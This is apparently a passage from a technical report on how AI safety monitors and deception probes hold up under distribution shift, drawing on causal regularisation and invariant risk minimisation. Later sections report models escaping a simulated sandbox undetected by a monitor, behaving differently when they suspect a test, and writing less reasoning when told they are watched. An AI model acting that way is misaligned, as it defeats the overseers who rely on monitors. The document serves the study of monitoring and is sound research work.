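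When the cue is known, a classifier can be protected against the worst case with little loss of overall accuracy. Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties on classifiers that judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. People who wrote contradictions often used words such as "not", so ordinary classifiers learn to associate negation with contradiction. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and negation. The conditional penalty, which suits this anti-causal task, greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and lowered overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

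## What is left to penalise when the inputs are effects of the target?

If every input is an effect of the target, a penalty on everything except the target's causal parents leaves the monitor with no inputs to use. A useful penalty has to separate the effects that stay reliable under distribution shift from those that don't. Many safety monitors are in this position because the misconduct comes before the text or activations they read, but whether this is true of a particular monitor depends on what its labels record.

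### Which way does causation run?

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives a simple rule for text datasets. Whichever of the input and the label came first is usually the cause, provided that someone then produced the other from it. The same task can therefore be causal or anti-causal, depending on how people collected the data. Predicting a writer's intent, for example, is anti-causal if the writer stated the intent before writing, but causal if other people judged it from the text.

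Applied to monitors, the rule gives these directions:

| Monitor | What the label records | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request classifier | A reviewer's verdict on the request | Text → label |
| Harmful-request classifier | The developer's order to write a harmful or a harmless request | Label → text |
| Prompt-injection detector | Whether an attacker inserted an instruction | Label → text |
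| Reward model | A judge's preference between two answers | Text → label |
| Deception probe | Whether the model intended to deceive | Label → activations and text |
| Deception probe | Whether a judge finds a false statement in the answer | Activations → text → label |

Language datasets often contain text written to order. Veitch and colleagues treated their sentence-pair task as anti-causal because annotators had to write a sentence that fitted a given label. A developer who has a language model write 1,000 harmful requests creates the same kind of data. Adding 1,000 real requests labelled by reviewers would mix both causal directions, and neither independence condition for text would suit the whole dataset. Such mixing is common, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025).

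A reviewer's verdict has causes besides the text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of the filters that remove harmful text from training data, had two linguistics students decide separately whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. The sample over-represented sentences on which automated filters disagreed, so ordinary text would probably be easier to judge. Even so, the reviewer's own standards are a parent of the label that the monitor does not observe.

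For deception, the supposed cause may not even exist. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, from a conditioned response. Their example of a conditioned response is a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to play in the garden. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be giving a conditioned response to the name, with no intent for a probe to detect.

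In another example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A developer who only compared the letter with the answer key would label this as deception, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add the explanation.

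A developer can avoid the question of intent by labelling the statement instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed an automated judge to "judge assertions, not motives" when it checked answers for falsehoods. The text causes the judge's label, and the activations that produced the text are a more distant cause. But the developer wants a probe because activations may reveal what the model believed when it wrote the answer, and this belief is a cause of the activations. Predicting the label from the activations is therefore a causal task, while predicting the belief from them is anti-causal. Anyone who chooses a penalty by causal direction must first decide whether the probe is meant to predict the label or the belief.

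### Two effects and no causes

Jiang and Veitch point out that when the target has no causal parents among the inputs, the rule "use only the causal parents" is vacuous. A small example shows what causal regularisation does in this case. Let the target $Y$ have variance 1 and two effects,

$$X_1 = Y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2,$$

where the noise terms are independent and also have variance 1. For a deception monitor, $X_1$ might be a probe's score on the model's reply to "Did you lie?" and $X_2$ a measure of how misleading the wording is. With weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the risk is

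$$R_0 = (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2 + \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 .$$

Least squares gives each input a weight of 1/3 and has a risk of 0.33. Now suppose that a second environment adds an independent shift of variance 1 to each input. The risk difference is

$$R_\Delta = \beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 .$$

Kania and Wit proved in general that the penalty is smallest at the causal weights, which are both zero here. As the penalty is strengthened, the monitor therefore approaches a constant predictor, which gives the average of $Y$ for every answer and has a risk of 1 and an AUROC of 0.5.

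This risk difference is the ordinary ridge penalty, so comparing the environments gives no reason to prefer one effect over the other. A moderate penalty does less damage. With $\lambda = 11$, both weights are 1/9 and the risk without a shift is 0.63. This penalty is right for a developer who expects shifts in both inputs up to six times as strong as in training, but it gives anyone else a needlessly high risk.

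If only $X_2$ shifts, the risk difference is $\beta_2^2$, and the monitor can keep using $X_1$:

| Inputs that shift in training | Weights under an infinite penalty | Risk when nothing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.33 |
| $X_2$ only | 1/2 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 1.00 |

The penalty keeps $X_1$ only because $X_1$ did not shift between the two environments. If the environments had differed in the follow-up question but not in the wording, the penalty would have kept the wording. A later shift of variance $v$ in the wording would then add $v/4$ to the risk, and the monitor would do worse than the constant prediction if $v$ exceeded 2.

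IRM gives the same results in this example. Its penalty is zero only if the monitor's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions in both environments. When both inputs become noisier, this condition can be met only if both weights are zero.

A deception monitor that reads the whole conversation sees some causes of lying in the prompt, such as an instruction or an incentive. If it used only those causes, it would give the same score to an honest answer and a deceptive answer to the same prompt. It could predict how often a prompt leads to lies, but not whether a particular answer is a lie.

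### Stability given the target

Methods for anti-causal tasks avoid this result by assuming that less can change. Kania and Wit allow any input to shift, whereas Jiang and Veitch allow a change only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of the target and some irrelevant attribute $Z$. The process that turns the target and $Z$ into text stays fixed. With fewer possible shifts, more predictors are stable, including predictors that use effects of the target. The conditional penalty then requires only that the monitor's score has a stable distribution among examples with the same label.

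Veitch and colleagues tested this idea on reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery, where the text explains the reviewer's score. They marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks correlated with the score, trained classifiers, and then switched the marks. The predicted score changed in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, compared with at least 2.8% with the marginal penalty. In a second test, the target was whether the product counted as clothing, and the irrelevant attribute was the reviewer's opinion of it. The marginal penalty made classifiers more sensitive to swapped adjectives, while the conditional penalty made them less so.

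Both penalties need a label for $Z$, unlike Jiang and Veitch's combination of a stable predictor $g$ and unstable features $h$. They prove that if $g$ uses only the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, and $h$ only the part that it does, then

$$g(X) \perp h(X) \mid Y .$$

The reason is that in their causal graph, the label blocks every path between the two parts. To enforce the condition, they penalise the size of

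$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\big(h(X) - \mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid Y]\big)\big],$$

which is the covariance of $g$ and $h$ within each class, averaged over the classes. Zero covariance is weaker than independence, and independence does not guarantee the right split, since the theorem runs in only one direction. Their training method, ACTIR, therefore has two more requirements. The stable predictor must do well by itself in each training environment, and adding an environment-specific multiple of $h$ must give the best predictor for that environment.

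Accuracy in a new environment, in per cent:

| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | ACTIR | ACTIR after ten labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, cue reversed | 10.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 28.2 | 60.0 | 70.3 | 85.3 |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 70.8 | 71.6 | 77.7 | – |
| Objects in sketches, after training on paintings, cartoons and photos | 65.4 | 65.6 | 62.1 | – |
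| Simulated data that violate the assumption | 11.6 | 69.6 | 43.5 | 64.2 |

In the first test, the stable input is right 75% of the time, and IRM and ACTIR both come close to that accuracy. The cue is right only 10% of the time in the new environment, so predicting the opposite of the cue would be right 90% of the time. ACTIR almost reaches 90% after ten labelled examples, while IRM stays at 74.3% because it has discarded the cue.

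The hospital result is the most persuasive because nobody added the cue on purpose. On the coloured digits, Jiang and Veitch chose the settings using validation data in which colour already pointed to the wrong answer 80% of the time. A developer would not have such data. They suspect that ACTIR did badly on sketches because all the training pictures had colour, so nothing in the training environments showed that colour was unstable. None of these tests used text or the activations of a language model.

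The last row matters most for monitors. In that row, the stable input directly influences the cue, so the two remain related even among examples with the same label. The penalty therefore enforces a condition that is false. Conversations are probably similar, because a person's intent affects how they discuss a topic.

A further problem with deception is that simple kinds of it may have separate mechanisms inside a model, as Smith and colleagues expect. If they do, the activations of "deceptive" answers are a mixture of several distributions. The distribution of activations given the target then changes whenever the proportions of the kinds change, even if every mechanism stays the same.

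### Rare misconduct

Perfectly stable effects still imply different conclusions when misconduct becomes rarer. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misconduct in environment $e$ are

$$\frac{P^e(Y=1\mid X)}{P^e(Y=0\mid X)} = \frac{P(X\mid Y=1)}{P(X\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{P^e(Y=1)}{P^e(Y=0)} .$$

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. On balanced data, its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 98.9%. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million answers the monitor flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so its precision falls to about 0.9%. Its recall, false alarm rate and AUROC don't change, because none of them depends on how common each class is.

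This change can lead invariance penalties to treat a stable input as spurious. If half the answers are deceptive in one training environment and a tenth in another, a flag from this monitor means a 98.9% chance of deception in the first and 90.9% in the second. No single classifier is optimal in both, so IRM discourages use of the flag, even though the monitor flags deceptive and honest answers at the same rates in each. Grunenwald and colleagues explain this conflict and keep the classes balanced in their experiments. IRM's success on their one anti-causal task, sorting film plots by genre, is therefore evidence only that it works when class frequencies are stable.

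A developer can avoid the conflict by resampling every environment to the same class proportions before training, as Jiang and Veitch did with their paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to adjust the monitor's probabilities for deployment. Moving from balanced classes to one deceptive case in 10,000 subtracts about 9.2 from the log odds. This corrects the probabilities but doesn't change the ranking, so the top-scoring answers are no more likely to be deceptive than before. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about one in 11,000.

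At such low frequencies, small changes in how often the monitor flags honest answers matter a great deal. If this false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, precision on balanced data drops only from 98.9% to 97.8%, which might go unnoticed. In deployment, precision roughly halves, and reviewers have twice as many honest answers to read.

Rarity also makes the penalties hard to compute. Computing the conditional penalty requires misconduct both with and without the irrelevant attribute in each training batch, but only 2.5% of batches of 256 random conversations would contain any misconduct. ACTIR's ten labelled examples would also be hard to collect. About five of the ten were positive in the simulation, where the classes were balanced, and finding five real cases at random would mean reviewing around 50,000 conversations. Developers therefore use misconduct that they have provoked or invented,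 but a lie told on instruction can differ from a spontaneous one, and then the inputs no longer have a stable distribution given the target.

Jiang and Veitch argue that their method, ACTIR, should help even when class frequencies change, because it still removes unstable features. They tested this on four photo collections with unequal classes. ACTIR scored 2.4 and 1.5 points higher than ordinary training on two collections and at most 0.2 points lower on the others. This is mildly encouraging, but classifying photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people is very different from a problem where almost every example belongs to one class.

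A monitor that predicts reviewers' verdicts is in a better position. The verdict on a given request need not change when harmful requests become rarer, so the relation between text and label can stay the same while the mix of texts changes. For this reason, Jin and colleagues predicted that classifiers would adapt to new domains more easily in causal tasks, and about 30 published studies of domain adaptation agreed with the prediction. The advantage weakens if the monitor misses details that influenced the reviewer, since the frequency of those details can also change.

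### When the definition of the target changes

Causal regularisation finds causal weights only if nothing shifts the target directly. Kania and Wit write that this assumption "cannot be easily relaxed", because the causal model may otherwise not be identifiable from the data. Redefining the target violates this assumption, because it changes the labels while the inputs stay the same.

In the example with two effects, let $Y$ measure how false the statements in an answer are and $X_2$ how misleading the answer is as a whole. The noise $\varepsilon_2$ is then misleading framing that contains no false statement, which the rubric of Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly excludes. Suppose that a company changes its policy between the two environments and has reviewers label how misleading the whole answer is. The new label is $Y + \varepsilon_2$, which is the same as $X_2$. The risk difference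 becomes

$$R_\Delta = 1 - 2\beta_2 ,$$

and it falls without limit as the weight on $X_2$ grows. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.17 and 0.67, and the risk under the new policy is 0.17. With $\lambda = 11$, the weights are −1.67 and 4.33 and the risk is 16.7, a hundred times as high. IRM makes the opposite mistake. The relation between $X_2$ and the label has changed, so IRM removes $X_2$, the one input that predicts the new labels perfectly.

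The definition of a lie can change in the same way. In their role-play tests, von Klinski and colleagues judged lies by the default assistant's beliefs. Judging them by the persona's beliefs instead would flip every label in their test with a shared persona prompt, and a flat-earther who said that the Earth is round would be lying. Each AUROC would become one minus its old value. Their new probe would drop from 0.976 to 0.024 on Llama, and the "Did you lie?" probe would rise from 0.328 to 0.672, with no change to the probes or the model. If a developer treated datasets with the two definitions as two environments, an invariance penalty would discourage the probe from using the facts at all.

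A developer can deal with a new policy by relabelling the old examples, but relabelling is harder when the label depends on what the model believed. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make it drop the claim. By contrast, when they had Gemini play characters from the honesty benchmark MASK, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt seems to have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. Changing the target from deception to "knowingly false statements" does not settle such cases, because someone still has to establish what the model believed.

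## Can training data reveal the cues that will shift in deployment?

Training data can reveal an unstable cue only if the cue's behaviour already varied between the training environments. Causal regularisation and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) have no other way to tell an unstable cue from a reliable feature. If deployment changes something that stayed the same throughout training, the monitor may be vulnerable to that change however strong the penalty is.

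### A cue that never shifted

In the earlier worked example, $X_1$ causes the target and $X_2$ is an effect of it. For a deception monitor, these were the strength of an incentive to lie and how flatly false the wording is. Suppose that the developer varies the incentive between the two training environments but asks the same simple factual questions in both, so that only $X_1$ shifts. With a shift of variance 1, the risk difference is

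$$R_\Delta = (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero for any weights that add up to 1, so among these, training selects the ones with the lowest ordinary loss. These are 0.5 and 0.5 for every penalty strength $\lambda$. If the wording then shifts in deployment with variance $v$, the risk is $0.5 + v/4$. At $v=100$ this is 25.5, compared with 1 for the causal weights.

Kania and Wit's guarantee does not cover this case, because any multiple of a zero shift is zero. Their cross-validation would not reveal the problem either. Apart from sampling error, the held-out risk difference is zero for every penalty, so the monitor would look stable to a developer.

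A small training shift in $X_2$ helps less than one might hope. The table gives the risk when the deployment shift in $X_2$ has variance 100:

| Variance of the training shift in $X_2$ | No penalty | $\lambda = 11$ | $\lambda \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.01 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 22.1 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes unlimited data. A shift of 0.01 raises the variance of the noise in $X_2$ from 1 to 1.01. If the noise is normally distributed, detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 160,000 examples per environment. The first column shows that varied data help even without a penalty, because least squares gives less weight to an input that is noisy in half of the training data.

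If the wording never shifts, equal weights are the better choice, with a risk of 0.5, half that of the causal weights. But the two training datasets are equally compatible with a wording cue that stays stable and one that later fails.

### How many environments does IRM need?

For IRM, the number of environments matters as well as how much they vary. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and $d_e$ spurious features, whose averages for each label differ between environments. They assumed unlimited data and a linear relation between these features and the classifier's inputs. Apart from degenerate cases, they proved that the best solution to the IRM problem relies only on invariant features if and only if the number of training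 environments $E$ satisfies

$$E > d_e .$$

An invented example with two cues shows what goes wrong below this limit. Suppose that all features have noise of variance 1 and that the cues have these averages for deceptive answers, with the signs reversed for honest ones:

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environment B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each cue is unstable, but their sum relates to the label in the same way in both environments. A classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal in both, so IRM allows it. A classifier that uses only the sum is 98% accurate, compared with 84% for one that uses only an invariant feature that averages 1. IRM selects the allowed classifier with the lowest risk, which combines the sum with the invariant feature and is 99% accurate. If both cues reverse in deployment, its accuracy falls to 7%. A third environment in which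 both cues average 1 would have ruled out the sum.

The original guarantee for IRM was more demanding. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, it requires roughly $d - r + d/r$ environments for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$. A linear probe has rank 1, so a probe on 768 inputs would need about 1,535 environments. Grunenwald and colleagues had 768 inputs and only two environments, yet IRM still removed much of the reliance on their planted cues. Arjovsky and colleagues called their own condition pessimistic and reported that two environments were often enough. The newer theorem may explain why, because its requirement depends on the number of spurious dimensions rather than inputs, and a single planted cue may occupy only about one dimension.

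Natural data probably contain many more spurious dimensions. Topic, length, language, politeness, role-play and the wording of the system prompt can all vary separately, and each may affect several of the thousands of directions in a layer. The largest collection of deception data described earlier has 28 sources. If each source were an environment, the theorem would cover at most 27 spurious dimensions. Most studies of penalties on text have used only two environments.

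Causal regularisation has no such minimum, because two environments are enough if the shift affects every direction. But it has a different problem with thousands of inputs. Its objective can be rewritten as

$$\tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\,R_A - \tfrac{\lambda-1}{2}\,R_0 ,$$

where $R_A$ refers to the shifted environment and $R_0$ to the reference one. If the shifted dataset has fewer examples than the probe has inputs, some weights will usually fit it perfectly while making arbitrarily large errors on the reference data. For $\lambda > 1$, larger errors there lower the objective without limit. The convexified version of the penalty avoids this, but it still has to estimate thousands of directions of change from too few examples.

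### More environments do not always help

The practical version of IRM, IRMv1, can fail no matter how many environments it has. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with a label and two inputs that are each +1 or −1. One input is a stable feature that differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The other is a cue that differs from the label at a rate $\beta_e$, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other.

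Write $a$ for the classifier's score when both inputs are +1, and $b$ for its score when the stable feature is +1 and the cue is −1. The scores for the opposite inputs are $-a$ and $-b$. For squared error, the penalty is zero if

$$\big(0.9a - 0.1b - 0.9a^2 - 0.1b^2\big) + \beta_e\,(a-b)\big(0.8(a+b)-1\big) = 0 .$$

The rate $\beta_e$ enters only as a multiplier, so scores that satisfy the equation at two rates satisfy it at every rate. One solution is $a=b=0.8$, which ignores the cue. Another is $a \approx 0.96$ and $b \approx 0.29$, which depends on the cue even more than ordinary training does (0.94 and 0.45). This solution has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 chooses it when the penalty is strong enough. These are the resulting losses, where a constant score of zero would have 0.50:

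| How often the cue is wrong | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | IRMv1, infinite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Adding any number of training environments in which the cue is wrong less than 28% of the time makes no difference. For the result to change, the cue's average error rate would have to be between about 29% and 71%.

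The damage here is limited to confidence. All three classifiers make the same yes-or-no predictions, and ordinary training and IRMv1 rank the four possible inputs in the same order, so those two have the same AUROC. A monitor with a fixed threshold could still perform worse. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of the problem, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training. The realistic danger is that the penalty doesn't help and the developer doesn't notice.

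Sampling error is also a problem. In a related example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample. With an infinite penalty, the only remaining solution gave every input the same score. An error of half a point is typical when a rate of 25% is estimated from 7,500 examples. A moderate penalty is less sensitive to such errors, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

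### Beyond the range of the training environments

With a non-linear classifier, an invariance found in training may hold only near the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a classifier that uses only invariant features near the training environments but also uses spurious ones everywhere else, as ordinary training would. This use of spurious features barely affects the IRM penalty, because almost no training examples fall outside the region where the classifier ignores them. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and one choice of the region's size, fewer than one in ten trillion do.

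In an environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls in the other region. If the cues are also strong enough and reverse, the classifier is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from a small correction. Similar results hold for other invariance penalties, including the penalty on the variance of the risk.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it. The result matters more for monitors that are neural networks, because a linear probe cannot switch between regions in this way. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction works only when the environments barely overlap, which lets the classifier in effect memorise them. Datasets from very different sources might well overlap that little.

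Whether an invariance found in training holds in deployment depends on how the two are related. Kamath and colleagues describe each environment by a parameter, such as the rate at which a cue is wrong. If the data distribution merely changes continuously with this parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough to ensure that the invariance holds elsewhere, because the distribution can start to change in a new way just outside their range. If the dependence is analytic, meaning that its form on any small interval determines it everywhere, almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM when there are finitely many possible inputs.

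The analytic case reasonably describes a deployment where instructions to lie become rarer but nothing else changes. Changing the value of its parameter does not represent a new kind of deception or a new group of users.

### When the cue overlaps with the signal

Even a developer who has found an unstable cue may be unable to remove it cleanly. In activation space, call the line between the average honest and average deceptive answer the signal direction. Suppose that the cue's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it and that the noise is equal in all directions. Erasing the cue then leaves

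$$\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$$

of the separation between the classes. If the averages were 3 standard deviations apart, they are now 2.4 apart, and the best linear probe's AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.955. The loss looks worse at the low false alarm rates that monitors need. With normally distributed noise and 1% false alarms, the share of deceptive answers that the probe catches drops from 75% to 53%.

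The loss from erasure can change a great deal when noise is unequal across directions. If the noise along the cue's direction had three times the standard deviation of the noise elsewhere, erasure would preserve 97% of the usable separation, because that direction contributed little to it. If the noise along the cue's direction had a third of the standard deviation of the noise elsewhere, erasure would preserve only 41%.

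A gentler option is to shrink the direction instead of erasing it. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on a linear probe with a ridge penalty. Multiplying the activations' component along one direction by $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to raising the penalty on that direction from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, so shrinking the component to a third of its size multiplies the penalty by nine. A probe without a ridge penalty triples its weight on that direction, which cancels the change.

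Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which a cue correlated at 0.9 with the core feature in training and not at all in the test. Shrinking the cue's direction reduced the test error when it was perpendicular to the signal. The benefit fell as the two directions overlapped more, and when they coincided, shrinking increased the error. With almost no ridge penalty, shrinking the cue's direction made no difference.

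Their test on a benchmark of graphs fits the theory less well. Shrinking raised accuracy in new environments from 65.9% to 69.6%, averaged over three runs that varied by about two points. The gain should fade as the ridge penalty gets weaker, but it disappeared at a medium strength and came back, at 1.4 and 2.4 points, when the penalty was very weak. With only three runs, this could be noise. The method shrinks only the directions that separate the training environments, so it doesn't shrink a cue that stays the same across them.

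One might hope to measure how many dimensions a cue occupies and then collect enough environments to satisfy the condition $E > d_e$. The obvious procedure is to count how many rounds of repeated erasure it takes until no new classifier can predict the cue. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that this count depends on the choice of coordinates. In their simplest example, $S$ and $N$ are independent normal variables, the concept is the sign of $S$, and the activations are

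$$X = (S + aN,\; N).$$

At $a=0$, one erasure removes the concept. For any other $a$, the probe finds the direction $(1,-a)$, which recovers $S$ exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves the perpendicular one, where the activation is proportional to $aS + (1+a^2)N$ and still contains some of $S$. Removing the concept then requires a second erasure, although the concept is one-dimensional in both cases and the activations contain the same information.

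The gap can be larger. In a simulation with eight coordinates and a concept that needs two dimensions, the count was two in favourable coordinates and eight in all 200 unfavourable ones. Accounting for the covariance of the activations, as LEACE does, gave a count of two every time. This solves the coordinate problem, but the estimated covariance still depends on which conversations the developer collected, and the count does not include any cue that was constant in them.

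### A new version of the monitored model

A probe's weights apply to particular coordinates, and an update to the monitored model can change what those coordinates mean. Suppose the new version encodes the same information, but its activations are $z = xA$, where $x$ is the old activation as a row vector and $A$ is an invertible matrix. The correct probe weights then change from $w$ to $A^{-1}w$. A developer who keeps the old probe computes $xAw$ instead of $xw$, which can be an entirely different quantity.

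The coordinates of a model's activations can change without any sign in its answers, because later layers can adapt to the new coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues cite a proof by Roeder and colleagues that, given sufficiently diverse data, many classifiers are identifiable only up to an invertible linear map. Two training runs can therefore produce the same predictions from differently arranged activations.

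In an extreme case, $A$ would be a random rotation of 4,096 coordinates. The probe's old weights and the correct new ones would then typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. With equal noise in all directions, a probe whose classes used to be 3 standard deviations apart would have an AUROC within about 0.01 of chance, while a refitted probe would perform as well as the original did before the update. An ordinary update starts from the old model's weights and probably changes the activations far less than a random rotation would.

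A causal penalty is poorly suited to such a change because causal regularisation assumes that a shift adds a term unrelated to the noise in the inputs. Here the added term is $x(A-I)$, which depends on the input itself. Using earlier model versions as training environments would help only if the next update changed the activations in similar ways.

The developer can instead run stored conversations through the new version and refit the probe. This works well for harmful requests, because a request remains harmful whichever model processes it. It works less well for deception, because whether a stored answer is labelled deceptive depends on what the old model believed, and the new model may believe something else.

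Monitors that don't read activations can also become less reliable when the model changes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one experiment, AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions.

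In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a more recent unnamed model. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The differences between models can't be attributed to the monitor alone, because a newer model may be better at escaping.

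### Suspicion of being tested

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a cue that can distinguish evaluation from real use. Developers often collect examples of misconduct by provoking it in tests, and current models often recognise these tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on 1,000 examples of misconduct from such tests and 1,000 honest answers from ordinary use. The model suspects a test in 96% of the misconduct examples and 5% of the honest ones (the 5% is invented). A probe that detects only this suspicion classifies 95.5% of these examples correctly. If the model later misbehaves in ordinary use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time whether or not it misbehaves, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

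If both classes come from tests, suspicion no longer predicts the label, but it also hardly varies. The model would have no suspicion in only about 40 of 1,000 runs, and few of those would contain misconduct. The developer would have almost no evidence on whether the probe works in the situation it is meant for.

Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's audit of its model Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that suspicion of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

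A system can also write differently when it knows it is monitored, which changes the monitor's input. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. More generally, optimising a system against a monitor breaks the assumption that distribution shifts are independent of the monitor.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task and one opening line.

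If the result holds more widely, whether suspicion predicts misconduct or honesty depends on how the developer builds the dataset. It predicts misconduct when all the misconduct comes from tests, as in the example of the 2,000 answers, but it predicts honesty when the dataset mixes Fable 5.2's runs with and without the extra line. Data from Fable 5.1 would have given little sign that the line mattered.

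## Does better training data or feature selection achieve more than a penalty?

Better training data probably achieves more than a penalty when a developer knows the spurious cue and can edit it without changing the label. Edited data worked better than a penalty in a direct comparison on medical notes, but studies of safety monitors have not made this comparison yet. Selecting features before training has also improved deception probes, by a lot on one test but only a little on another.

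### What randomising a cue does

Ordinary training uses a cue because the cue carries information about the label. Suppose that the label $Y$ shapes the content of a text, while a cue $C$ merely correlates with the label. If content and cue are independent among examples with the same label, the classifier with the lowest expected loss has the log odds

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid \text{content})}{P(Y=0\mid \text{content})} + \ln\frac{P(C=c\mid Y=1)}{P(C=c\mid Y=0)} .$$

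In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones concerned security. The last term then adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the score of every security request, which raises a 50% estimated probability of harm to 80%. If the developer collects 300 more harmless security requests and 300 more harmful requests on other topics, the term becomes zero. Using the topic as a proxy then no longer improves the fit in ordinary training, and the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength.

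Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) prove in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* that the best classifier on such data also has the lowest worst-case error across all possible later changes in the link between cue and label. The proof assumes that nothing else changes and that the content can be recovered from the text.

A classifier may still use a randomised cue to correct other inputs. If one activation coordinate equals $Y + C$ and another equals $C$, subtracting the second from the first gives $Y$. This use is harmless as long as both equalities continue to hold.

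Randomising a cue is easier than penalising it when a simple edit changes the cue, such as a user's opinion at the end of a prompt. Randomising is harder when nobody knows what the cue is. IRM has an advantage in that case because it only needs environments in which the cue's reliability varies. Randomising is also harder when the edit changes the label. Deleting an instruction to lie can turn a lie into an honest answer, so von Klinski and colleagues forced true and false answers under the same instruction.

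Edits can also leave the cue in place in another form or introduce a new one. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text classifiers for unknown cues and tests them by editing, instructs its editing model that swapping in a synonym does not count as removal. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that people asked to rewrite sentences without negation may introduce a different shortcut.

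### The same wording under both labels

A request's bluntness is a cue that a language model can edit. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests as indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. Every monitor tested was also more likely to miss the indirect versions.

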